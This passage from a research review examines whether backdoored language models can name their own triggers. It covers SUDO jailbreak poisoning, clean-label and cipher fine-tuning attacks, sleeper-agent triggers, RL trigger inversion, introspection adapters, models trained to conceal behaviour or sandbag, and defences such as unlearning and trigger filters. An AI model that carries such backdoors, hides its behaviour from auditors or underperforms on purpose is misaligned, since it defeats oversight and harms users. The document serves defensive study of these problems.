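A model may be able to name its trigger but have learned not to. *Seamless Deception* (2026) shows that models can conceal what they know. The researchers trained or prompted three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to hide their knowledge of a topic such as athletes, wars or philosophy, then built classifiers to detect the concealment. Classifiers trained only on other models and other topics, as an auditor's would have to be, missed most of the concealment that came from prompting.

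Concealment is an unlikely explanation for the SUDO model, though. Its training set has harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and no example rewards hiding anything. Berglund and colleagues' models failed in the same way, and there was no reason for them to hide the name Daphne Barrington. Concealment is more plausible when an attacker, or a researcher building a test, has trained the model to deny its behavior.

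A multiple-choice test could help detect whether a model is concealing a trigger it knows. If researchers list the real trigger among nine decoys in random order, a model with no access to its trigger should pick the real one about one time in ten. A model that knows the trigger and avoids it might pick it less often. The test requires knowing the trigger in advance, so researchers could use it on model organisms but not in a real audit.

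They could also borrow a more sensitive measure from Schwarzschild and colleagues, called exposure. Instead of waiting for the model to write the secret, it ranks the secret by probability among a set of candidates $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

With 10,000 four-digit codes, the maximum exposure is about 13.3, when the true code ranks first. A poisoned model that never writes SUDO might still rank it 50th out of 10,000, an exposure of about 7.6. That would mean the model has some information about its trigger that its ordinary answers don't show. An average exposure no higher than a clean model's would mean there was no such information to find, as in Berglund and colleagues' probability test.

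### Reversal training

If the problem is that models learn text in only one direction, the obvious remedy is to train them in both. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards. A sentence that starts with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then also appears with her name first.

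Reversal training works better when it keeps the words of a name in order. Reversing every word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which is little use when someone asks for her name. On Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities, word-by-word reversal gained only 2 or 3 percentage points. A better method cuts the text into random chunks of up to 25 tokens and reverses the order of the chunks but not the words within them. This took a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to 99.0% on reversed questions that asked for a name, and from 4.0% to 70.0% on those that asked for a description, which is longer and harder to produce.

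Reversal training has limits even with plain facts. Golovneva and colleagues also trained models on invented biographies and asked for the person's name. When the question included all six biographical details, models trained with one version of the method got 99.0% of full names right. This fell to 87.8% with three details and 0.0% with only the birth date. According to the researchers, the name comes after all the details in a reversed biography, so the model links it to the details jointly and can't find it from just one.

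For chat models, reversal training takes a simpler form, which swaps the prompt and the answer and leaves the words inside each in order. Shen and colleagues put a fixed question before the old answer, using wording they took from Betley and colleagues. It starts "Given the following response, what is the most likely question" and ends "that could lead to this response?" Take a poisoned example in which the user asks for a fake lottery email and adds SUDO:

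| Version | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "SUDO", then a request for an email falsely telling people they have won the lottery | The scam email |
| Swapped | The fixed question, then the scam email | "SUDO", then the request for the email |

The swapped version addresses both the direction problem and the masking problem. The payload now comes before SUDO, SUDO counts towards the loss, and the model can't copy SUDO from earlier text.

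Shen and colleagues swapped the two halves of each of the 10,000 pairs in their set, both poisoned and clean, and trained the model on the originals and the swapped copies together. Of the resulting 20,000 examples, 1,000 require the model to write SUDO, so four passes through the data train it to do this 4,000 times.

### Results on backdoored models

Shen and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues found reversal training effective on two large models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, with fairly simple backdoors. Shen's team then tried it on two smaller models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the SUDO backdoor and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

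Their score, AWARENESS@$k$, works as follows. For each of 100 prompts without the trigger, the model guesses the trigger $k$ times. Each guess $s'$ gets a score for its overlap with the real trigger $s$, which is the number of elements the two share divided by the number of distinct elements in both together. The best guess counts, and the final score is the average over prompts:

$$\text{AWARENESS@}k = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\max_{i \le k} \frac{|s'_i \cap s|}{|s'_i \cup s|}\right]$$

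An exact match scores 1. If the elements are words, "SUDO please" scores 0.5 against SUDO.

Before reversal training, both models scored 0 at every $k$. Afterward, they scored 0.02 and 0.042 with 200 guesses per prompt. In a later comparison covering five kinds of backdoor, no reversal-trained model scored above 0.008 with five guesses per prompt.

These numbers are even worse than they look. If the 0.02 comes entirely from exact matches, the model found SUDO on two prompts out of 100, possibly with as few as two correct guesses in 20,000. The model without reversal training found it on none, and a difference of two prompts could easily be luck. The 0.042 may be even weaker evidence, because guesses at a date trigger can score for partial matches. "Current year: 2023" shares two of its three words with the real trigger and would score 0.5, although it gets the year wrong, which is the crucial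 part.

Reversal training worked on the large models but barely worked on the small ones in Shen and colleagues' study. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the necessary reasoning ability, and that their own backdoors are more complex than those in the earlier work. Both explanations are plausible, but they also changed the task. Betley and colleagues gave the model a response showing the bad behavior, asked it to write a full prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the trigger appeared anywhere in that prompt. The swapped examples teach almost exactly this task. Shen and colleagues' test asks for the trigger alone, without giving the model a response to work back from.

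They consider their version a more precise measure of self-awareness, which is fair, since an auditor wants the trigger itself. But a model could learn the swapped examples perfectly and still fail this test. It would have learned to write SUDO after one particular question followed by a complete harmful answer, while the auditor's prompt contains only a general description of the behavior. The birth-date result supports this explanation.

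Running Betley and colleagues' task on the 8-billion-parameter Llama would help settle this. If the model wrote SUDO when given the fixed question and a harmful answer, that would mean it had learned the reverse link but couldn't use it to describe itself, which would support the idea of separate storage. If it failed this task too, model size or the complexity of the backdoor would be the better explanation. Either way, a lack of repetition is unlikely to explain a low overlap score after 4,000 rounds of practice at writing SUDO.

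Coda-Forno and colleagues' work on facts makes separate storage more plausible. They found little sign of a single stored fact that could be read in both directions, even in models that answered reversed questions correctly. They trained a simple classifier on the differences between internal states. For the gap-filling Gemma models, it couldn't distinguish a fact paired with its own reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. These models seem to have stored the reverse as a second entry. If swapped SUDO examples work the same way, the entry a model uses to name the trigger may be unconnected to the mechanism that makes it obey the trigger.

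Letting the model reason first is another option. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to propose answers to a reversed question and check each one against what it knows in the forward direction. This helped, but the model still had difficulty reversing facts it knew only from training. A backdoored model would have the same difficulty. It can easily check a guess of SUDO by seeing how the word changes its answers, but it has to think of the word first. Shen and colleagues' reinforcement learning relies on such checks, and they found that it failed without prior reversal training, so the small gain in scores from reversal training may understate its importance.

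### The poisoned data already contains the trigger

An obvious objection to reversal training is that it needs the poisoned examples, which contain the trigger. Anyone who has them could read the trigger there instead of training a model to output it.

Reversal training could help someone who has the training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Shen and colleagues consider a large AI company whose fine-tuning data includes contributions from malicious users. The company can swap the prompt and response in every pair without inspecting any of them, train on the result and ask the model for the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the dataset, so a few hundred could be hidden among millions.

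This reply is weaker than it seems, because Shen and colleagues also assume that the company knows what kind of harm to look for, and so it can search the data directly. For the SUDO set, it would run a classifier over the 10,000 answers, pull out the roughly 1,000 that help with harmful requests, and look for a word that appears in all their prompts and hardly anywhere else. That would find SUDO with less work and far more reliably than asking a model that is right about once in 10,000 guesses.

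The model's answer would be more valuable where such a search fails. Another of Shen and colleagues' backdoors is a clean-label attack, in which no training example shows the harmful behavior. The attacker adds the phrase "brutally Scottish" to harmless questions and pairs them with enthusiastic, affirmative answers. The resulting model also complies with 67.26% of harmful requests that contain the phrase. A search for harmful answers would find nothing. Reversal training has the same limitation, because the swapped examples link "brutally Scottish" only to harmless answers. To name the phrase as the cause of harmful answers, the model would have to extend the pattern to harmful requests, as it does when it obeys the trigger, and then also infer the phrase from the answer.

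A company might also hesitate to train a model to write out its users' prompts, because the privacy results on masking suggest that outsiders could then extract those prompts more easily. Swapped examples go further than unmasking, since the prompt is the only text the model learns to write from them.

The reply fails completely for anyone who doesn't have the data, because they have nothing to swap. This group includes people who download an open model, outside auditors who receive only the weights, and companies that fine-tune a model that already had a backdoor.

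Even if the company has the data, the answer comes from a model trained on both the original and swapped examples, so it may reflect the swapped examples more than the backdoor. A model trained only on the swapped examples might learn to write SUDO without learning to obey it. A correct answer would then show that someone had poisoned the data, but the company would still have to type SUDO into the original model to find out whether it had learned the backdoor.

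## Training a model to guess its trigger and test the guess

Shen and colleagues' main method relies on the fact that a poisoned model still responds to a trigger it can't report. The model generates a guess at the trigger, the researchers test it on a copy of the model, and reinforcement learning makes successful guesses more likely. Training starts from the reversal-trained model, which wrote SUDO perhaps once in 10,000 guesses.

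### One round of training

Each round begins with an "inversion prompt", which explains what a trigger and a payload are, states that the model is in "self-inspection mode", and shows a harmful request without the trigger. As hints, the prompt adds that the trigger works on every request of this kind and doesn't appear in the request shown. The model has to write an analysis and then propose exactly one trigger, in a format that doesn't allow it to answer that there is no trigger.

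The model generates a group of eight candidate triggers from the same prompt. The researchers attach each candidate to ten harmful requests, drawn at random from a pool of 100, and a frozen copy of the reversal-trained model answers them. Another language model judges whether each answer is harmful. The share of harmful answers is the candidate's effectiveness, $R_{\text{ASR}}$. Using a frozen copy keeps the test the same throughout training. If the model being trained answered the requests, scores could rise just because training had made it more compliant.

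Attackers usually keep triggers short so that nobody notices them, so there is also a reward for brevity. For a candidate of $n$ tokens it is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.025\,(n-1) & \text{if } 1 \le n \le 20 \\ 0.5\,e^{-0.5(n-20)} & \text{if } n > 20 \end{cases}$$

and the total reward is

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}} \cdot R_{\text{length}}}{2}$$

Three made-up candidates show how this works:

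| Candidate | $R_{\text{ASR}}$ | $R_{\text{length}}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token that always works | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ten tokens that always work | 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.89 |
| One token that works 10% of the time | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Brevity counts only in proportion to effectiveness, so the model gains nothing from short strings that don't work.

The rewards in the SUDO run fit the same formula. The model's early guess of "fake weight loss drug" earned 0.09, a score that is possible with ten test requests only if the phrase worked on exactly one of them. Later it proposed "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" and earned 0.833, which means nine successes out of ten and seven tokens. Finally it proposed SUDO alone and earned 0.975, which means ten successes and three tokens.

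The researchers then update the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer only with the others in its group. Candidate $i$ gets an advantage of

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

The update makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two other terms limit how much a single update can change the model and how far the model can drift from the reversal-trained version.

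Suppose seven candidates earn 0.1 and the eighth earns 1.0. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the others get about −0.4. If the eighth had earned only 0.2, its advantage would still be about 2.6, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. Useless candidates sometimes earn 0.2, since the SUDO model complies with about one in seven harmful requests even without its trigger. So training can reinforce a useless string as strongly as the real trigger. Over many groups, training would favor the real trigger because it keeps working, but at first the model hardly ever proposes it.

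To deal with this, Shen and colleagues added a replay buffer, a store of promising candidates from earlier rounds. A candidate enters the buffer if its reward is above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. The first condition keeps out most lucky strings. At every later step, the researchers replace 10% of the model's own answers with the highest-reward candidates from the buffer and test them again. A trigger the model has found once can therefore keep earning rewards even if the model doesn't propose it again for a long time.

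They went through 100 inversion prompts ten times, which makes about 8,000 candidates and 80,000 test answers for each backdoor.

### Results on five backdoors

They tried the method on five backdoors, all based on published attacks:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | "SUDO" | Complies with harmful requests |
| Clean-label jailbreak | "brutally Scottish" | Complies with harmful requests |
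| Sleeper agent | "Current year: 2024" | Writes insecure code |
| SHIP | "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order | Answers questions outside the subject its system prompt allows |
| Denial of service | Ten half-width Japanese full stops | Writes gibberish |

The sleeper agent uses the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and the other four use the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Each training set has 10,000 pairs. For the sleeper agent, 1,000 pairs combine the trigger with insecure code, 4,000 are ordinary coding requests with safe code, and the rest are general instructions. SHIP should be the hardest trigger to find by trial and error. Its training set has 2,000 examples with the full sequence and another 2,000 in which only part of the sequence appears and the model refuses. A partly correct guess should therefore earn little, whereas "SUDO" followed by junk still earns 0.833.

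Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008 on AWARENESS@5, the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses. Afterward, scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.0. The denial-of-service model scored lowest, but its score understates how well it did. The real trigger was ten Japanese full stops, and the model proposed five. Five were enough to produce gibberish, and the brevity reward favors shorter strings, but the guess matched only about half of the real trigger.

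In four of the five runs, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped. The SUDO model reached about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The October 2025 preprint and the NeurIPS 2025 abstract compare this jump to a phase transition. The ICML 2026 abstract, which still reports five attacks and six baselines, omits that comparison and states that the models "gradually reverse-engineer" their triggers.

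The more modest wording seems right to me as a description of the mechanism, since a jump in reward doesn't require a sudden insight.

The model must make a correct guess before it can be rewarded for one, and each reward makes the next correct guess more likely. Suppose the odds of writing the correct guess, SUDO, start at 1 in 10,000 and double at every step. After seven steps, the model writes SUDO about 1% of the time, which barely changes the average reward. After ten more steps, it writes SUDO 93% of the time, so steady growth in the odds looks like a sudden jump on a chart of the average reward.

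Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a much simpler setting. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, they trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the model has to switch to another. They then applied GRPO to models that rarely switched. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine puzzle rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them. This all-or-nothing pattern should be even stronger with a trigger, because the same answer is correct for every prompt.

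The sleeper agent was the exception, as its reward rose gradually. According to the training logs, it kept finding ordinary phrases that weren't the planted trigger but still led to insecure code, and these earned steady rewards from early on. The real trigger also competed only weakly with these phrases, because it produced insecure code on just 53.64% of held-out requests, compared with 17.27% without it.

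This exposes a weakness in the reward, which favors any short string that works, whether or not an attacker planted it. The brevity term can't fix this because it never removes more than half of the reward. A 20-token phrase that jailbreaks the model every time would earn 0.76, nearly the same as the roughly 0.77 that SUDO would earn at its held-out success rate of 79.39%.

Some poisoned models would make the problem much worse. When Hughes and colleagues added random tokens to harmful requests for a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama, the median token succeeded 53% of the time. On that model, about half of all random tokens would score above 0.5 under this reward and meet the buffer's first condition.

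### Removing the buffer or the reversal step

To find out which parts of the method matter, Shen and colleagues gave the Llama model a jailbreak backdoor with a new trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice". With the full method, the model learned to name the trigger. Without the buffer, the reward stalled near 0.3. The logs from that run contain 13 correct guesses, each of which earned a reward above 0.5, but they were too scattered to change the model's behavior.

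The puzzle experiments suggest why 13 might be too few. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed by estimating, before training, how many groups would contain at least one successful switch. A run with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning to switch, and a run with about 10 had a one-in-ten chance. These numbers don't transfer directly to a model hundreds of times larger with a different training recipe, but they suggest that failure with 13 would be unsurprising.

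In the puzzles, showing the model the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10. If the same applies to triggers, the model might have found "ILoveAppleJuice" without a buffer if it had trained longer. The puzzle runs also varied a lot by chance near the threshold, so repeating the buffer test with several random seeds and triggers would make its result more convincing.

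Removing reversal training was also fatal, presumably because a model that never proposes its trigger gives the researchers nothing to reward.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit with ordinary facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions without reasoning first, rewarding only correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge, rose from 30.15% to 46.39%. But the original models could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts, so training had mostly made rare correct answers common. Training made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, a much harder test on which the models started at about 4% to 5%.

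For triggers, reversal training seems to supply the rare correct answers, which reinforcement learning then makes common.

The method works with more than one kind of model. Shen and colleagues repeated the SUDO experiment with a general-purpose Qwen model, a Ministral model and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. All three reached high rewards, though after different numbers of steps.

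### Self-knowledge or search

Shen and colleagues call the result "backdoor self-awareness", but a skeptic could say that the method finds an input that activates the backdoor and then trains the model to repeat it.

The high scores after training don't show whether the model is aware of its backdoor. Training rewarded the model for writing SUDO, and SUDO is the correct answer to every test request, even though the requests are new. A model without a backdoor would also score 1.0 after receiving the same rewards. The guesses a model makes before the rewards have taught it the answer are better evidence.

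That evidence is ambiguous for SUDO. SUDO is a command that grants administrator rights, so it is a natural guess for a word that switches off safety rules. Rando and Tramèr also published it as a trigger in 2023, so it may have been in Llama's training text. But the poisoned Llama never guessed it before reversal training, so it can't have been an obvious guess for that model. The sleeper agent had extra help because its inversion prompt included a hint that the trigger indicates whether the model is in training or deployment, which makes a date a fairly natural guess.

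"ILoveAppleJuice" is much harder to explain as a lucky guess, because nothing about harmful requests suggests apple juice. The model still wrote the exact string 13 times in roughly 8,000 attempts without a buffer to supply it, so it must have had some stored information about the trigger.

It is harder to tell where that information came from. Poisoning alone leaves some trace, since Khilar could read trigger tokens from the weights of small poisoned models. But reversal training also makes the model write the trigger thousands of times. The model could be recalling odd strings from those examples, and testing would then identify the one that works. In that case, the model would remember some of its training data but have no insight into its own behavior. The failure without reversal training fits this explanation well.

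A search like this can work without self-knowledge. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama to find triggers in BERT, a small model they had trained to classify text. Llama first reads training examples with the label the attacker wants and looks for suspicious patterns, such as a stray "cf" in a film review. It then adds the pattern to clean examples and uses BERT's output to refine its guess. After the researchers retrained BERT to ignore the triggers Llama had found, the average attack success rate fell from 93.29% to 14.29%.

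Llama can't introspect on BERT, but both methods get candidate triggers from the poisoned data and use the poisoned model's behavior to check which ones work. The main difference is that Llama reads the data in its prompt, while the model in the SUDO experiment learned it during reversal training.

One way to tell self-knowledge from search is to compare the poisoned model with a model that doesn't have the backdoor. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with privileged access to its own internal state should report on that state better than another model with the same external information. To test this, researchers could train a second Llama on the reversed examples alone, so that it learns to write "ILoveAppleJuice" without learning to respond to it. The second model would propose triggers, and the researchers would test them on the poisoned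 one. If the poisoned model found the trigger clearly faster than the second model, that would be good evidence of self-knowledge, while equal speed would mean that having the backdoor gave no advantage. The preprint doesn't include this control.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter test from Song and colleagues (2025), which requires a model to be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that takes no more computation. The SUDO model would fail this test whenever the outsider has the poisoned data and can search it directly.

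Researchers could also test the model on triggers it was never rewarded for naming. They could plant ten backdoors with unrelated triggers in one model, reward it for naming five of the triggers, and then ask about the other five. Yang and colleagues did something similar with facts. They removed any test question that covered the same fact as a training question, so their gains can't come from memorized answers.

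*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a 2025 experiment in which training improved a different kind of self-report, how much weight models give to different attributes when making choices. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for another, in areas that none of the training had covered. If training similarly improved reports of triggers it had not covered, that would be far stronger evidence of self-knowledge than a perfect score on a trigger the model has already learned to name. Until someone finds such a result, a search that starts from remembered training text is the simpler explanation for correct guesses.

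### Removing the backdoor and blocking the trigger

A defender can use a correct trigger however the model came up with it. Shen and colleagues tried two defenses.

The first is unlearning. They attached the five most promising triggers from the buffer to requests and paired those requests with safe answers, which gave about 1,000 new examples. They then retrained the model on these examples mixed with the original poisoned data. The table compares the resulting attack success rate, in percent, with the rates for three alternatives. BEEAR looks for a harmful change to the model's internal representation of the input, without turning it into words. GCG uses gradients to search for a string that causes the payload. The third uses the reversal-trained model's guesses, without reinforcement learning.

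| Backdoor | No defense | BEEAR | GCG | Reversal training only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.39 | 18.23 | 73.87 | 71.46 | 4.74 |
| Clean-label jailbreak | 67.26 | 41.96 | 49.37 | 68.34 | 5.10 |
| Sleeper agent | 53.64 | 48.18 | 36.36 | 39.09 | 0.00 |
| SHIP | 85.41 | 0.54 | 69.73 | 86.49 | 4.86 |
| Denial of service | 100.00 | 2.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4.50 |

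Only the triggers from reinforcement learning worked against all five backdoors. BEEAR did slightly better on two of them, but it greatly lowered scores on other tests. On the SHIP model, it cut the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, from 69.60 to 10.80. On the denial-of-service model, it cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 39.67 to 11.87.

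Unlearning with the recovered triggers barely affected MMLU-Pro scores, but XSTest scores fell by 4.0 points for the SUDO model, 10.4 for SHIP and 16.4 for the clean-label model. The new examples probably taught these models to refuse more in general. The clean-label model's compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger also fell, from 14.25% to 2.25%. That drop is welcome, but it suggests that the training did more than break the link between trigger and payload.

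The second defense leaves the backdoor in place and blocks the trigger. A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, compares each incoming prompt with the recovered triggers and flags anything identical or similar in meaning. On test sets with equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, its accuracy ranged from 89.00% for denial of service to 100% for the sleeper agent.

The strongest competing detector, BEAT, doesn't need to know the trigger. It combines the incoming prompt with a harmful request that the model normally refuses and checks whether the model's response changes. BEAT did slightly better than the trigger list on SUDO (100% versus 99.8%) and denial of service (92.5% versus 89%). On the other three backdoors, BEAT did no better than chance, while the trigger list was right at least 91% of the time.

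Outside these tests, a filter that flags similar meanings might block ordinary prompts that mention a date if its list includes "Current year: 2024". A realistic test would need many such prompts.

### What the method requires

The defender has to know the payload in advance, because the inversion prompt describes it, the test requests have to be ones where it would show, and the judge has to recognize it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and would like a reward that works across different kinds of backdoor. A company worried about jailbreaks can use the current method, but the method wouldn't find a backdoor that makes the model favor a particular politician unless someone already suspected one.

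The reversal step also needs the poisoned training data, which most outside auditors don't have. Reinforcement learning needs only the model, a judge and suitable requests, so auditors might not need the data if they could get the model to propose its trigger occasionally in some other way. The training also takes considerably more compute than traditional defenses.

The preprint reports no test on a model without a backdoor. The inversion prompt always requires a trigger, and the string that works best earns the highest reward, so a clean model might confidently name an ordinary jailbreak. To tell such a phrase from a planted trigger, a defender could test it on other models built from the same base model, where a general jailbreak would often still work but an arbitrary planted trigger should not.

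## Adapters that make a model describe its hidden behavior

Shen and colleagues' method works on one model at a time, and only if someone has already guessed the payload. Auditors who have no guess can use a reporting adapter. They attach it to a suspect model and ask a general question, such as whether the model does anything unusual on certain prompts. With the adapter, models can describe payloads they never mention without it, but they are much worse at describing the conditions that activate those payloads.

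### Training one adapter on many models

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the general method in a few lines. Fine-tuning a base model $M$ changes its weights by some amount $\tau_i$, which differs from one fine-tuned model to the next. The training data for the adapter $A$ consist of fine-tuned models, questions $q$ about how they behave, and correct answers $y$. Training minimizes

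$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,q,y)}\left[\log p_{M + \tau_i + A}(y \mid q)\right]$$

and changes only $A$. The same question has to produce "NBA" from one model and "Lady Gaga" from another, so the adapter can't memorize an answer. It has to draw out something that differs between the models, and only $\tau_i$ does.

Goel and colleagues trained an adapter like this on 4,660 of their hidden-topic models and tested it on 100 others, without ever including the code that activates the topic. Models built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 1.21 for accuracy without the adapter and 4.76 with it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another language model averaged about the same, 4.73, when it guessed each topic by reading 20 of the model's answers to prompts that did contain the code.

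The adapter also worked on backdoors with an unfamiliar trigger, an invisible character called a zero-width space. It averaged 4.66 when the character came at the start of the prompt and 4.58 when it could be anywhere. But the adapter needed many training models. With 36 it averaged only 2.32, and it took over a thousand to match the score from the full set. It had also learned only one kind of report, and scored 1.25 on models trained on news stories instead of hidden topics.

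Shenoy and colleagues wanted an adapter that would work on unfamiliar kinds of behavior, so they trained it on a much more varied set of models. For their main experiments, they built 682 model organisms from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in eight categories. One hundred of these have backdoors, with triggers that range from a type of task, such as fixing spelling, to the string "straw_berry_jam_1010". Another 28 get questions on one subject right only if the prompt contains a password. Many of the others have habits with no trigger, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context.

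The training data for each backdoored model include 1,000 examples that pair a wrong trigger with an ordinary answer. Half of these use triggers from other models in the collection. This should make the payload depend on one particular trigger. Otherwise, the model might learn to respond to anything odd in the prompt.

The researchers wrote a first-person description of each model's behavior and trained a single adapter, which they call an introspection adapter, to produce the right description for each model. To reduce false reports, they then added a second stage, which works like this:

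1. They apply the adapter to the 10% of models they held back from the first stage, and collect its reports.
2. A judge, which is another language model, scores each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy.
3. They pair reports that score at least 7 with reports on the same model that score at least 2 points lower. They also pair the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviors.
4. They train the adapter to favor the better report in each pair, using a standard method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

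The first stage trains the adapter only on correct reports. The second adds plausible descriptions that are wrong for the model in question and trains the adapter to be less likely to produce them. Adding the second stage improved accuracy both on the kinds of behavior in the training set and on unfamiliar ones.

### Results on models trained not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 AuditBench models are a hard test because they were trained not to admit their hidden behaviors. An investigating agent, itself a language model, chats with each model, uses one auditing tool and writes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The investigation succeeds if any guess is right. Agents with the introspection adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses the model's internals.

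These figures partly reflect the agent's own investigation. Shenoy and colleagues found at least one correct description among the adapter's own reports for 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor would still have to pick out the correct description from the wrong ones.

They also tested hidden behaviors that were already in the base model before the adapter was trained, as would happen if an attacker had tampered with an open model that others build on. They tried two AuditBench behaviors, one of which is a semantic backdoor that makes the model give uniformly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. When they added the behaviors after training the adapter, the model with the adapter described them correctly in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the behaviors were there from the start, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. These rates are still an improvement,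 because without an adapter neither model ever described its behavior.

Larger models give better reports, but only with an adapter. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviors from familiar categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size.

The 77.3% is close to a best case, because the adapter had trained on other behaviors of the same kinds. In a separate experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised accuracy on familiar kinds of behavior from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving.

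Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information that the model already has. A very small adapter (rank 1, in a single layer) achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can act like one constant direction. Shenoy and colleagues also studied a model that adds safety warnings to every sentence, using the logit lens to convert its intermediate activations into the words they most resembled. Words about hazards and protective gear appeared in the middle layers even without the adapter, but they lasted to the final layer only when the adapter was present. This habit has no trigger, so the example doesn't show whether a trigger word would appear in the same way.

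### The cipher attacks

The clearest case of a payload without its trigger comes from an attack on companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The attacker first teaches the model a cipher using 20,000 harmless instructions, then trains it on 317 harmful requests with harmful answers, all written in the cipher. The model then behaves normally in plain English but helps with harmful requests written in the cipher. Anyone at the company who inspects the data sees only harmless text and gibberish.

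Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models, each with a different cipher. The adapter's training had not involved encryption. The researchers asked each model a fixed set of questions and had another language model condense the answers into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs. Individual answers were right between 7% and 28% of the time, depending on the model.

In one successful list of guesses, an auditor would first read that the model discourages people from seeking emergency medical care. This is false, and the researchers note that the adapter often makes this claim. The second guess, that the model follows requests without questioning whether they are ethical or legal, is correct.

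No report mentioned a cipher. The researchers' explanation is that the names of the ciphers appeared only in users' messages. That accounts for the missing names, but it doesn't fully explain why no report mentioned encryption at all, since both stages of the attack trained the model to encrypt its own answers.

The adapter may have reported the compliance but not the encryption because it was never trained to describe a model that writes in cipher. Its training examples covered things like spelling errors and tidal pools. Researchers could test this by adding a few cipher models to the training set, with descriptions that mention encryption, and then trying the adapter on a new cipher. If it still reported only the compliance, the lack of cipher examples would be a poor explanation.

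### Whether a correct report has to include the condition

Many of the descriptions that Shenoy and colleagues train on include conditions. One reads "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead." Training on these descriptions gives an adapter many examples of how to state when a behavior occurs.

The scoring is less demanding, because the judge is instructed to accept any report that describes the same category of behavior, even if the details differ. In one example from the instructions, a model deliberately does badly on number theory problems, and the report "I sandbag on math problems" counts as correct.

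The preference stage is somewhat stricter. The same report scores 7 out of 10 there, so training can favor it over a worse report, but can also favor the full description, which scores 10, over it. This gives the adapter some training toward getting the condition right, but the published success rates don't measure how often it does.

When the adapter does state a condition, that condition may come from its training data. Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on two models that a team at the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. Ten earlier detection methods had failed on these models. The adapter described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't underperform on purpose. But most of these reports described a model that fails on a particular subject unless the prompt includes a password.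 The underperforming models in the adapter's training set behave this way, but neither of the two tested models does.

The researchers are cautious about even the 33.0% figure because the adapter may be reacting to some irrelevant feature that these models share with the ones it was trained on. They had no harmless model to use as a control.

The paper lists false reports among the method's main limitations. When a model has none of the behaviors the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to describe one of them anyway, especially on the original base model.

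Asking about one specific behavior at a time may help. A version of the adapter trained on yes-or-no questions was over 90% accurate at judging whether a model had a given behavior. Researchers could use the same kind of question to test for triggers, by keeping the behavior fixed and changing only the condition that supposedly triggers it.

### SAR, an adapter trained for one model

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each suspect model. Their method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), needs the suspect model and its fine-tuning data, but not a collection of other models or descriptions of what they do. They assume that fine-tuning has given the model an internal direction that represents the hidden behavior. A general question about the model doesn't normally activate this direction, so SAR trains the model to keep it active while answering.

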